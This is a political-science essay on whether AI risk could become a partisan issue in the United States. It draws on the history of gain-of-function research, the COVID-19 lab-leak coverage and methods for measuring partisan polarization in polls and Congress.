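# Will AI Risk Become a Partisan Issue? The Precedent of Gain-of-Function Research

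## What partisan polarization is and how it is measured

Partisan polarization is the division of politics along party lines. An issue is partisan when a person's party strongly predicts their view of it, as it long has for abortion and gun laws in the United States. Before 2020, the debate over research on dangerous viruses took place mainly among scientists and was not partisan. Republicans and Democrats drifted to different sides after COVID-19 emerged and a dispute began over whether it came from a laboratory. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also disagree about how much harm their technology could do. Whether the American parties will divide over that risk too is mainly a question about party politics, and answering it requires some agreement on what a party division is and how to recognize one.

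### Two risks and a hypothesis

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as altering microbes to make insulin for diabetics (Czopek, *What the heck is ‘gain-of-function’?*, 2026). The political argument is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread. Supporters think these experiments show which mutations to watch for in nature and help in designing vaccines. Critics say that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic, and that safer methods such as computer modeling might teach as much. The Congressional Research Service sets out both cases for legislators in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). It doubts that anyone has the data to settle the question, partly because no single body collects reports of laboratory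 accidents.

The lab-leak hypothesis is the view that COVID-19 began with an escape from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, rather than with natural spread from animals. It is unproven, and the origin of the virus is still disputed. A leak need not involve gain-of-function research, since a laboratory can also lose control of a virus that was collected in the wild and never altered. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Czopek that there is "zero credible evidence" that a gain-of-function experiment produced the virus, which is a narrower claim than that no laboratory was involved.

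AI risk means the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Worries about jobs, children's use of chatbots, and the electricity and water that data centers consume are separate, and they could divide the parties differently. For example, a poll in which both parties object to a nearby data center is not evidence of what either party thinks about losing control of AI.

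### Five things that can divide by party

"The parties disagree about AI" could mean at least five things.

| What can divide | Virus research | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about facts | Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory? | Could AI systems escape human control? |
| Level of concern | How worrying is a laboratory accident? | How worrying is such a loss of control? |
| Policy preference | Should the government stop paying for risky experiments? | Should developers need approval to train the strongest models? |
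| Trust | Are virologists and health agencies honest? | Are AI companies and their regulators honest? |
| Salience | Does the issue affect anyone's vote? | Does the issue affect anyone's vote? |

Salience is how much attention and weight people give an issue, regardless of which side they take. The public may also trust one party to handle an issue better than the other, which political scientists call issue ownership.

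Parties can disagree about facts without disagreeing about rules. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the COVID-19 virus had probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority held that a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible. Both sides could still support the same laboratory safety rules, because even someone who thinks an accident is only possible has a reason to want safer laboratories.

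Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* compares answers to two questions about government. Between 2024 and 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share of Republicans who thought the federal government had too much power fell from 75 to 58 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 25 to 66 percent. Over the same year, answers on whether the government was doing things better left to individuals and businesses barely changed, with 74 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats saying that it was. Gallup speculates that Democrats interpreted the second question as one of general principle, but acknowledges that no experiment has tested this. If so, answers about trusting "the government" to oversee AI could flip with the next president while views on whether anyone should oversee it stay the same.

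A partisan gap in the importance people attach to an issue should be compared with the gap on other issues. Around the November 2026 midterm elections, Gallup found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a higher Democratic rating for AI would not by itself mean that AI had become a Democratic cause.

### Politicians, voters and plain dislike

There is little doubt that the parties in Congress have polarized. Each has become more uniform in its voting and the two have moved further apart, according to research that Druckman and Levy (2021) review in *Affective Polarization in the American Public*. By contrast, Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, found little or no sign that citizens' policy positions had grown more polarized over the preceding two or three decades. They distinguish this kind of polarization from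 party sorting, in which people's policy views come to match their party more closely.

Sorting is easy to mistake for people changing their minds. Suppose a town has 100 voters, 50 who want stricter laboratory rules and 50 who do not, and each party draws equally from both groups. Over ten years, everyone who wants the rules joins one party and everyone else joins the other. The parties began with the same mix of views and now hold opposite ones, although nobody has changed their mind and the town is no more divided than before. Poll results broken down by party would look the same if voters had stayed in their parties and been persuaded to change their views.

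Politicians and voters can also divide at different times. If leaders split first and voters follow, the likely cause is party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or allied media about which side of an issue its supporters should take. If voters split while Congress is still cooperating, something else must explain the division.

Dislike of the other party is a separate kind of polarization. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in the 1970s to about 20 by 2020. *I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason 2015) argues that this kind of bias and anger can rise without people's positions on issues moving as much. Dislike now has little room left to rise. *Partisan Views*, a Resources for the Future report on climate opinion, cites a 2023 survey in which 93 percent of Democrats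 viewed the Republican Party unfavorably and 95 percent of Republicans viewed the Democratic Party unfavorably. Because this hostility exists even when the parties agree on an issue, it is not evidence that a particular issue has become partisan.

### The partisan gap and its weaknesses

The partisan gap is the share of Republicans giving an answer in a poll minus the share of Democrats giving it, in percentage points:

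partisan gap = % of Republicans − % of Democrats

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether the government should ban a certain type of virus experiment, and 180 of the 400 Republicans (45 percent) and 120 of the 400 Democrats (30 percent) say yes. The partisan gap is +15 points. A negative number would mean that a larger share of Democrats than Republicans said yes.

A 15-point gap between the parties is modest compared with their typical gap on political values. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that Republicans and Democrats differed by an average of 39 points across 30 questions about those values, while white and nonwhite adults differed by 17.

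The gap between the parties doesn't show what share of either party holds a view, so it should be reported alongside both parties' shares. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* tracks 24 issues from 2003 to 2023. The gap on same-sex marriage stayed fairly constant while support rose in both parties. The gap on foreign trade widened because Democrats grew more favorable while Republicans' views stayed the same. Gallup counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, and pollsters who exclude them get slightly different figures.

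Then there is sampling error. For a share near one half, the margin of error in points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of people in the group. For all 1,000 adults in the invented poll that gives about 3 points, the figure a news story would print. For 400 Republicans it gives 4.9, and the same for 400 Democrats. The gap subtracts one uncertain number from another, so its own margin is larger still:

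√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 7 points

A gap of 15 points is therefore probably real, but one poll cannot show a trend. Two polls may not show one either. The margin of error on the change between two such gaps is about 10 points, so a rise from 15 to 22 over a year could be chance. Actual surveys have larger margins than the formula gives, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, and weighting adds error. Pew Research Center (2025) reports a margin of 4.2 points for one group of 957 people, where the formula gives 3.2. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* says that almost any two polls are too few to measure a change reliably, and that a series moving steadily in one direction is better evidence.

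Polls can reliably show how opinion changes over time only if they ask the same question in the same way. In January 2003, 68 percent of respondents favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43 percent did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes this experiment and warns that the move from telephone to online polling between about 2014 and 2020 disrupted some long-running trends, especially on questions where people on the phone used to volunteer "don't know." The order of questions also affects answers. In December 2008, 88 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just rated President George W. Bush, compared with 78 percent if they had not.

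Survey questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement can exaggerate partisan differences, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they hear. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, randomly gave people either a claim or its opposite, such as that Pope Francis had or had not endorsed Donald Trump. Without this bias, the two versions should have produced the same rate of belief, but on most questions they did not. The tendency to agree was stronger among very conservative and strongly liberal respondents than among less ideological ones. For some of the rumors, reversing the statement cut the difference between the parties in half. A question that asks people whether they agree that a virus "escaped from a lab" carries the same risk.

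Offering a "don't know" option can change the gap more than any of this. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions and gave a random half the option. It raised the rate at which people declined to answer from 0.05 to 15 percent and lowered average support for the policies from 67.3 to 58.8 percent. On four of the eight issues, the difference between well-informed and poorly informed respondents shifted by more than five points, and the effects were concentrated on less salient issues. Elkjær and Wlezien compared respondents by knowledge, not party, so applying the result to Republicans and Democrats is an inference, but many people have no settled view on technical subjects like virus experiments and AI.

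Leaving out people who say "don't know" can change the size of a partisan gap even when nobody's answer changes. Suppose that 40 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats in the invented poll had said "don't know." The gap is 15 points when everyone is counted. If the undecided are dropped, as they are in some published tables, support becomes 75 percent among the remaining Republicans and 37.5 percent among the remaining Democrats, a gap of 37.5 points.

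### Votes, sponsors and witnesses

For legislators the equivalent measure is the party difference in a vote, the share of one party's members voting yes minus the share of the other's. Harbridge, in *Is Bipartisanship Dead?*, lists it among the standard measures of division in Congress, where scholars usually ignore the sign:

party difference = | % of Republicans voting yes − % of Democrats voting yes |

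If 198 of 220 Republicans (90 percent) and 63 of 210 Democrats (30 percent) vote for a bill, the party difference is 60 points.

Congress often votes along party lines. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) counts the recorded votes on which a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other. In 2025, these made up 85.3 percent of all recorded votes, more than ten points above the previous record. Many were near-automatic votes on the president's nominees. Still, a single party-line vote on AI in such a year would hardly distinguish AI from other issues before Congress.

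Leaders also choose which bills come to a vote. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, House Republicans had two pension bills. One had 15 Republican and 6 Democratic cosponsors (members who formally add their names to a bill) and cleared its committee 36 to 2. The other had 32 Republican cosponsors and one Democratic cosponsor, and cleared its committee 28 to 19. The leadership brought the second bill to the floor, where 208 of 210 Republicans and 46 of 206 Democrats voted for it, a party difference of 77 points. Someone looking only at that vote would conclude that the parties could not agree on pensions.

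Agreement on final passage can also understate how divided the parties are. Majority parties need help to pass most things. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?* describes research by James Curry and Frances Lee, who found that over three decades majority parties achieved just 10 of 254 policy priorities without support from the minority party. A lopsided yes vote may mean only that the sponsors had already removed what the other party would not accept.

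Cosponsorship measures bipartisanship before party leaders choose which bills get a vote. Harbridge calls a bill bipartisan if at least 20 percent of its cosponsors come from the party opposite its sponsor. The two pension bills had 29 and 3 percent. Good Authority's *Congress is more bipartisan than you think* reports that bipartisan cosponsorship coalitions declined by less than 20 percent between 1973 and 2006. Among cosponsored bills that reached a recorded vote, the bipartisan share fell much more, from 84 percent in the 1973–74 Congress to 51 percent in the 1995–96 Congress.

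*Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting only cosponsors who signed on the day of introduction, which Dobson and Lollis regard as the clearest signal of initial support across parties. A bill with ten such cosponsors, three of them from the other party, scores 0.3, and a member's score is the average over the bills they sponsored. Scores based on only a few bills are unreliable, so Dobson and Lollis adjust them toward the chamber average. The same caution applies to any narrow subject on which members have introduced only a handful of bills. Cosponsoring a bill also commits a member to little, since most bills never become law.

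Committee hearings show whom each party trusts. The majority picks the subject and most of the witnesses, and the minority usually names one or two of its own. When both parties invite the same sort of expert, they at least agree on who counts as an expert. When one party calls scientists to answer for their conduct and the other calls scientists to defend them, the parties no longer trust the same people, regardless of what happens to any related bill.

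### What would count as AI following the same path

Three developments together would justify saying that AI risk had become partisan as gain-of-function research did. The partisan gap on identically worded poll questions would widen over time by more than sampling error can explain. Sponsors of bills on AI risk would increasingly come from one party, with the other party's share of cosponsors falling below roughly Harbridge's 20 percent threshold. And when the presidency changed parties, the new administration would reverse its predecessor's rules. Durable oversight, by contrast, consists of rules and review bodies that keep working after control of government changes hands.

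The third sign, a policy reversal under a new administration, is the easiest to misread. A reversal counts as partisan only if the new administration singles out the rule and either replaces it with something different or drops it. For example, a federal policy on risky pathogen research, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. On the day Trump took office in January, the White House told agencies to consider postponing any rule not yet in force, and the Congressional Research Service judged the policy's future uncertain as a result. But the order covered pending rules on every subject, and new presidents of both parties routinely issue one like it, so a delay of that kind is weak evidence of a partisan split over virus research.

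## Enhanced bird flu viruses, 2011 to 2019

The 2024 policy on risky pathogen research was the latest in a series of federal rules that grew out of an often bitter argument among scientists over bird flu. The argument lasted from 2011 until the pandemic.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a strain of avian influenza. By one estimate it killed about 60 percent of the people who caught it, but most of them caught it from animals, and it seldom spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got much the same result with a different type of experiment. In both cases the altered virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for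 people. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no single strain had them all. Natural H5N1 might therefore already have been partway to spreading among mammals.

The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the government. Its members worried that the papers would give instructions to a weapon-maker. David Relman, a microbiologist then on the board, told The New Atlantis in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that the board first decided unanimously that the researchers should report that H5N1 could evolve this way but leave out the exact mutations. In early 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight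 months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

Officials then called the board's members to Bethesda, Maryland, and gave them new drafts, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* recounts. The members now had to choose between printing everything and printing nothing. NIH's director, Francis Collins, argued for publication. So did Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the work and who would clash with Republican senators over such research a decade later. The board voted to publish, which was less of a reversal than it looks because partial publication, the compromise it had first preferred, was no longer an option. Michael Imperiale, one of the members, found the public health case for sharing the data compelling. Relman dissented because he thought the risks were too high.

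### Accidents and a funding pause

In the summer of 2014, three accidents at federal laboratories became public within weeks of each other. On June 5, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident"* (2014) put the number at 84 and attributed the incident to a failure to follow safety practices. On July 1, workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. It then emerged that CDC had unknowingly sent another government laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill. None of the accidents involved an experiment to enhance a virus, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make mistakes.

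That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss the safety of pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, helped organize it. Some wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments and others thought that went too far, so they settled on a two-paragraph statement calling for an assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it. Hundreds also signed a rival statement, from a group called Scientists for Science, expressing confidence in existing safety standards. One of the group's organizers, the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello, said on a podcast that "you cannot tell scientists what to work on."

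On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the dangerous diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Scientists could still test natural viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

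NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In November, the U.S. Government (2014) issued guidance that required work under contracts to stop but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop. Seven of the 18 projects later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The numbers are small, but some virologists say the effects were broader. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal flu was put on hold, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. He suspects that grant reviewers misunderstood the work.

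### How many deaths to expect

The pause was supposed to give the advisory board time to weigh risks against benefits. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, offered an estimate of the risk in 2014. They started with records of infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four levels of containment. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, includes a summary of their results. They put the chance of creating a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent for each year that one laboratory did such work, and the death toll of that pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. Multiplying the chance by the toll gives the expected number of deaths per laboratory-year:

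0.1% × 2 million = 2,000

0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million

Those two products match the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby published. Both use the higher probability, and the lower one would give 200 and 140,000. These expected numbers are averages, not forecasts. In almost every year a laboratory would cause no pandemic deaths, and the average is high only because a pandemic, though rare, would kill so many people.

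Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which warned of pitfalls in such estimates. He started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own H5N1 work, and calculated that a laboratory escape would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities imply one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, an interval more than three million times shorter.

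Most of that difference comes from disagreement over how much the precautions reduce the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of ordinary high-containment laboratories, and Fouchier argued that his laboratory was not ordinary. He had a point, because an average is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. But no accident record could confirm a figure like 33 billion years, and precautions work only when people follow them, which staff failed to do in the CDC anthrax accident.

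The advisory board commissioned its own assessment, a report of about 1,000 pages by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year, a 50-fold range, that an accident in this kind of research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. The top of that range equals what Lipsitch and Inglesby thought possible for a single laboratory.

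The two sides also disagreed about benefits. Kawaoka said that the ferret work had already been useful, for example by showing that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. Lipsitch doubted that results from one strain would hold in another. He pointed to a mutation that had crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory but later gave the same kind of virus an advantage in nature, after the strain had evolved further. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) also made a moral argument in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They took from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics, the rule that an experiment may endanger lives only if its benefits outweigh the danger and cannot be obtained more safely. On that view, even a useful experiment is wrong if a safer one could provide the same benefits, so better estimates of the risk could not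 have settled that part of the dispute.

### The review that replaced the pause

The government had planned to finish in under a year, but took more than three. The board delivered its advice in mid-2016, and the White House science office issued guidance based on it on January 9, 2017, eleven days before Barack Obama left office. Any agency that adopted a suitable review process could resume funding. The only agency that ever did was the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, which adopted one that December, under Donald Trump. NIH lifted the pause the same day.

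HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covered fewer experiments than the phrase "gain of function" suggests. It applied only to enhanced pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It excluded natural viruses and viruses that scientists modified for surveillance or vaccine production. It also did not cover private research that received no federal money.

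The funding agency decided which proposals to refer to a group of specialists at HHS, who came from fields including biosafety, law and ethics. The group judged each one against eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. It was to recommend against any project that failed a criterion, but the funding agency made the final decision.

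Critics thought this was an improvement but saw loopholes in it. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He worried about the test for safer methods. A proposal to find out whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets will always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Inglesby objected to the exemption for surveillance, since a scientist's reason for making a new strain does not change how dangerous it is. Kawaoka said he would propose experiments that the pause had prevented.

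The policy stayed in place when the presidency changed parties. Officials under a Democratic president wrote the guidance, officials under his Republican successor carried it out, and Collins ran NIH under both.

### Republicans and Democrats on the same side

A scientist's field was a better guide to their position on the experiments than their politics. Virologists were prominent among the defenders. The critics included epidemiologists, biosecurity specialists and some microbiologists. One of these microbiologists, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, recalled in Undark's *Amid the Turmoil of Covid, Biosafety Legislation Gets Political* that he had sparred with both Fauci and Republicans in George W. Bush's administration. Some scientists held mixed views. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, thought laboratories could do the work safely but did not want the public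 to have a blueprint.

People did occasionally use political insults. On the same podcast as Racaniello, his colleague Dickson Despommier wondered whether the Cambridge group was "a reactionary rightist group." The label fit poorly, since three months later a Democratic administration announced the kind of moratorium that some of the group had wanted. The Blaze (2014), a conservative outlet, quoted the White House's explanation of the moratorium at length.

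Roll Call's *CDC Chief Pledges to Improve Safety After Biohazard Lapses* (2014) described sharp questions from both parties at the July hearing on the 2014 accidents, even though Republicans controlled the House, the CDC director served a Democratic president, and the midterm elections were less than four months away. The Republican chairman, Tim Murphy of Pennsylvania, called the lapses "sloppy and inexcusable" and asked whether a six-week delay in reporting the H5N1 shipment was a cover-up. Diana DeGette of Colorado, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, also criticized CDC, saying it had had ample warning before the anthrax accident, as CIDRAP's *Congress probes lapses at high-containment labs* reported.

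The same subcommittee met again on November 2, 2017, now with a Republican in the White House. The hearing covered the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that handle pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that the program lacked independence, because CDC and the Agriculture Department agency that jointly ran it also had laboratories that it supervised. CDC had inspected its own laboratories until 2012.

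Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, opened the hearing by describing a "wash, rinse, repeat" cycle of accident, news coverage, outrage and short-lived reform. DeGette agreed, saying that she had sat through such hearings for 15 years, and warned that "something very bad is going to happen unless the CDC acts." *Concerns over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens* (2018), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, also shows members of both parties pressing officials on independent inspection. Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, had assumed that 10 or 15 sites handled such pathogens and was stunned to learn that there were 276. He went furthest, asking about capping the number, suggesting a separate inspection agency, and saying that he was ready to change the law.

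### Was the issue just too obscure?

Perhaps the parties agreed only because hardly anyone was paying attention. The public barely knew the term "gain of function" before COVID-19, and scientists argued about the research mostly in journals and in meetings with officials. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense expert at George Mason University, told Undark in 2022 that biosafety was too narrow and technical to win anyone an election unless a politician could tie it to a larger partisan issue.

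That is a good explanation for why voters did not split by party. People cannot take their party's side on a question they have never heard of, and party leaders had little reason to signal a position on it.

It is a weaker explanation for Congress. The members at these hearings had read the audits and questioned the officials, and the House had returned to the subject repeatedly, including at a 2015 hearing on the military's accidental shipments of live anthrax. The presidency changed parties between 2014 and 2017, so each party had a chance to embarrass the other's administration. Even so, Griffith and DeGette criticized the agencies for the same failings under both administrations.

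But it was also easy, because the accidents had made nobody ill, so there were no deaths to blame on anyone, and a hearing does not require a vote. Both hearings were about handling pathogens safely in laboratories, which no politician opposes, rather than about whether the government should pay scientists to make viruses more dangerous.

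## How news media covered the lab-leak hypothesis

Party leaders had stayed out of the debate over gain-of-function research because it was obscure. That changed early in 2020, when a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan and a Republican senator asked whether it was connected to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where scientists studied coronaviruses.

### From a question to a "debunked" theory

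On January 30, 2020, Tom Cotton of Arkansas warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that the outbreak could become a global pandemic. He added that Wuhan had China's only laboratory at the highest biosafety level. According to Tablet, a magazine critical of the early coverage, Business Insider linked his remarks five days later to theories about a Chinese biological weapons program, which Cotton had not mentioned. Cotton raised the laboratory again on Fox News in mid-February, saying, "We don't have evidence that this disease originated there," as quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Corrects 15-Month-Old Headline Falsely Calling Wuhan Lab Theory ‘Debunked’*. He still thought China's dishonesty made the question worth asking.

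The Washington Post covered Cotton's comments on February 17 under the headline "Tom Cotton keeps repeating a coronavirus conspiracy theory that was already debunked." The New York Times called the idea a fringe theory. Cotton responded on Twitter with four possible explanations, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Cotton's theory on virus origin no longer dismissed* (2021) summarizes. He considered a natural origin most likely, followed by an accident during legitimate research. He thought the accidental release of an engineered weapon was less likely than either, and a deliberate release very unlikely.

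The Post had quoted Richard Ebright, the Rutgers critic of gain-of-function research, but he told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the article left out his statements supporting the leak hypothesis. He also called Cotton irresponsible for seeming open to a link with biological warfare on Fox News. Al Tompkins, a journalism ethics expert, rewatched the interview and found Cotton "pretty nuanced." Tompkins said the host had pushed Cotton toward the bioweapon claim, "but he didn't go there."

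Scientists soon gave reporters more reason to treat the matter as settled. Later that week the medical journal The Lancet published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned talk of a laboratory origin as conspiracy theory. One signer was president of the EcoHealth Alliance, which had used U.S. government grants to fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute. In March, Nature Medicine published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2," in which five scientists argued from the virus's genome that nobody had engineered it. They also considered an accidental escape implausible.

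Cable news began using the phrase "Wuhan lab" often on April 15. Mentions peaked the next day and faded by April 27. Nearly all of them were on Fox News, according to the GDELT Project's *Mentions Of “Wuhan Lab” Back On Television News*, which draws on a database of television broadcasts. At the end of April, President Trump endorsed the lab-leak theory without giving explicit evidence. CNN and MSNBC then began to mention the laboratory, though still less than Fox.

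### The reversal of May 2021

The World Health Organization sent a team to Wuhan in early 2021. Its report in March called for more research and left every hypothesis open. On May 5, the former New York Times science reporter Nicholas Wade published an essay that made the case for a leak but acknowledged there was no definite proof of either explanation. In a letter to the journal Science, eighteen scientists called for a deeper investigation. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, had opposed the ferret experiments years earlier.

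On May 17 the fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew a September 2020 article that had ruled out laboratory manipulation, according to AllSides' *Media Bias and The Lab Leak Theory*. On May 23 the Wall Street Journal, citing U.S. intelligence, reported that three researchers at the Wuhan institute had sought hospital care in November 2019. Three days later President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin.

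The Post corrected its Cotton story on May 28. It removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus." The Times did not change its own story, although its writer David Leonhardt called the early dismissal "a classic example of groupthink, exacerbated by partisan polarization."

The media's self-criticism over its lab-leak coverage was based on very little new evidence about the virus. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that it followed no new proof of a leak, and Ebright said that everything known in May 2021 had been available for at least a year.

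Biden's review did not settle the virus's origin either, and it remains disputed. The New Atlantis reported in 2025 that several federal agencies, including the CIA, have since favored a leak, with "low" or "moderate" confidence. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that spread from animals was the best supported hypothesis but that nobody knew conclusively, according to an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025). Some of the scientists who wrote that article also wrote the "Proximal Origin" paper. Also in 2025, the Trump administration replaced some federal COVID-19 websites with a page calling a lab leak the virus's true origin, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

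### Facebook's ban on the "man-made" claim

Through 2020 Facebook mostly handled disputed claims about the virus by showing them to fewer people and attaching warnings once a fact-checker had rated them false. It removed only claims it thought could cause imminent physical harm, such as that drinking bleach cures the disease. On February 8, 2021, it added the claim that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it would remove, and said that accounts that kept sharing it might lose access altogether. Facebook reversed the decision on May 26, the day of Biden's order, citing "ongoing investigations." Both announcements appear in Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page that Facebook kept updating.

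The wording did not cover the escape of an unaltered virus, but Facebook's fact-checkers could still rate a post about such an escape as false, which would limit the post's reach.

In July 2021, a Facebook employee explained the ban in an email to Nick Clegg, a company executive. NCLA (2023), a civil liberties group, reproduced the email as a court exhibit. The employee wrote that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more." Facebook had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had rated false, although it had no assessment that they caused harm. "We shouldn't have done it," the employee wrote. The email supports the charge that political pressure affected moderation, since Facebook adopted the ban 19 days after Biden took office. But it describes general pressure to remove more, not a request from officials about this particular claim.

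### How researchers measured the coverage

Rozado (2021), in *Prevalence in News Media of Two Competing Hypotheses about COVID-19 Origins*, counted terms associated with each hypothesis in the headlines and text of popular news outlets. Rozado divided each count by the total number of words published in the same period, so that an increase in overall news output would not look like increased interest in either hypothesis. Terms for a natural origin, such as the names of animals that might have carried the virus, were most common between February and April 2020. Terms for a leak were rare for most of 2020 and peaked in the last week of May 2021. Most of the increase came from Fox News, the New York Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The first three lean right, so a sudden change of view in the liberal press does not explain most of the spike.

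Rozado also tested whether coverage changed around six events, using a 14-day window. All three sets of leak-related terms were significantly more common after Wade's essay, and the trend in two of them changed significantly at Biden's order. These results suggest that the essay and the order may have influenced coverage, but other events around the same time could also explain the changes. The Science letter and PolitiFact's withdrawal both came within two weeks of the essay, and the Wall Street Journal's report, which Rozado did not test, appeared three days before Biden's order.

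Word counts also cannot distinguish an article that supports a hypothesis from one that ridicules it. Rozado separately analyzed which words appeared in similar contexts and found that by 2021 articles often associated a lab leak with terms for racism. The method could not show whether writers were calling the hypothesis racist or complaining that fear of being called racist had discouraged reporters from investigating it.

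*How Right-Leaning Media Coverage of COVID-19 Facilitated the Spread of Misinformation* (Motta, Stecula and Farhart, 2020) counted news stories that mentioned the virus alongside terms such as "made in a lab," "hoax" and "bioweapon." Between February 1 and March 23, 2020, right-leaning outlets ran 3,839 such stories and mainstream outlets ran 1,541. The count did not distinguish articles promoting a hoax from articles debunking one. The paper also analyzed a mid-March Pew survey of 8,914 adults. After adjusting for political and demographic differences, it estimated that 34 percent of people who got their news only from right-leaning outlets believed someone had made the virus in a laboratory on purpose, compared with 17 percent of those who mainly used left-leaning outlets.

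Motta and colleagues found no significant link between right-leaning news and the belief that the virus was made by accident. They still counted that belief as misinformation, and *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, another communication study from 2020, also listed an accidental leak among conspiracy theories. Respondents to the Motta survey could answer that the virus was developed intentionally in a lab, was made accidentally in a lab, came about naturally or did not exist. Someone who suspected that a natural virus had escaped from a lab had no accurate answer to choose. The results are therefore evidence about belief in a deliberately made virus, but not much evidence about the lab-leak hypothesis as a whole. The researchers also warned that they could not observe which stories people had seen, or fully separate the effect of the news from the politics that led people to choose it.

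Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, studied 6,985 stories about the pandemic in general from major newspapers and the ABC, CBS and NBC networks between March 1 and May 26, 2020. From mid-March, newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists. Network news mentioned the two about equally, or scientists more, depending on the word list used to count mentions. Newspaper articles averaged 1.59 mentions of politicians, compared with 1.33 in recent articles on global warming, where coverage had taken many years to reach that level.

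To measure polarization, Hart and colleagues took passages that mentioned only one party and used software to place each on a scale based on its vocabulary. Passages about Republicans and Democrats differed significantly in every month, with no clear trend. Reporters therefore used different language around the two parties, but perhaps only because a Republican president and Democratic governors were doing different jobs. Coverage was less political by the measure in *Politicizing the pandemic*, which found partisan framing in only about one in ten newspaper articles, though far more often in national papers than in local ones.

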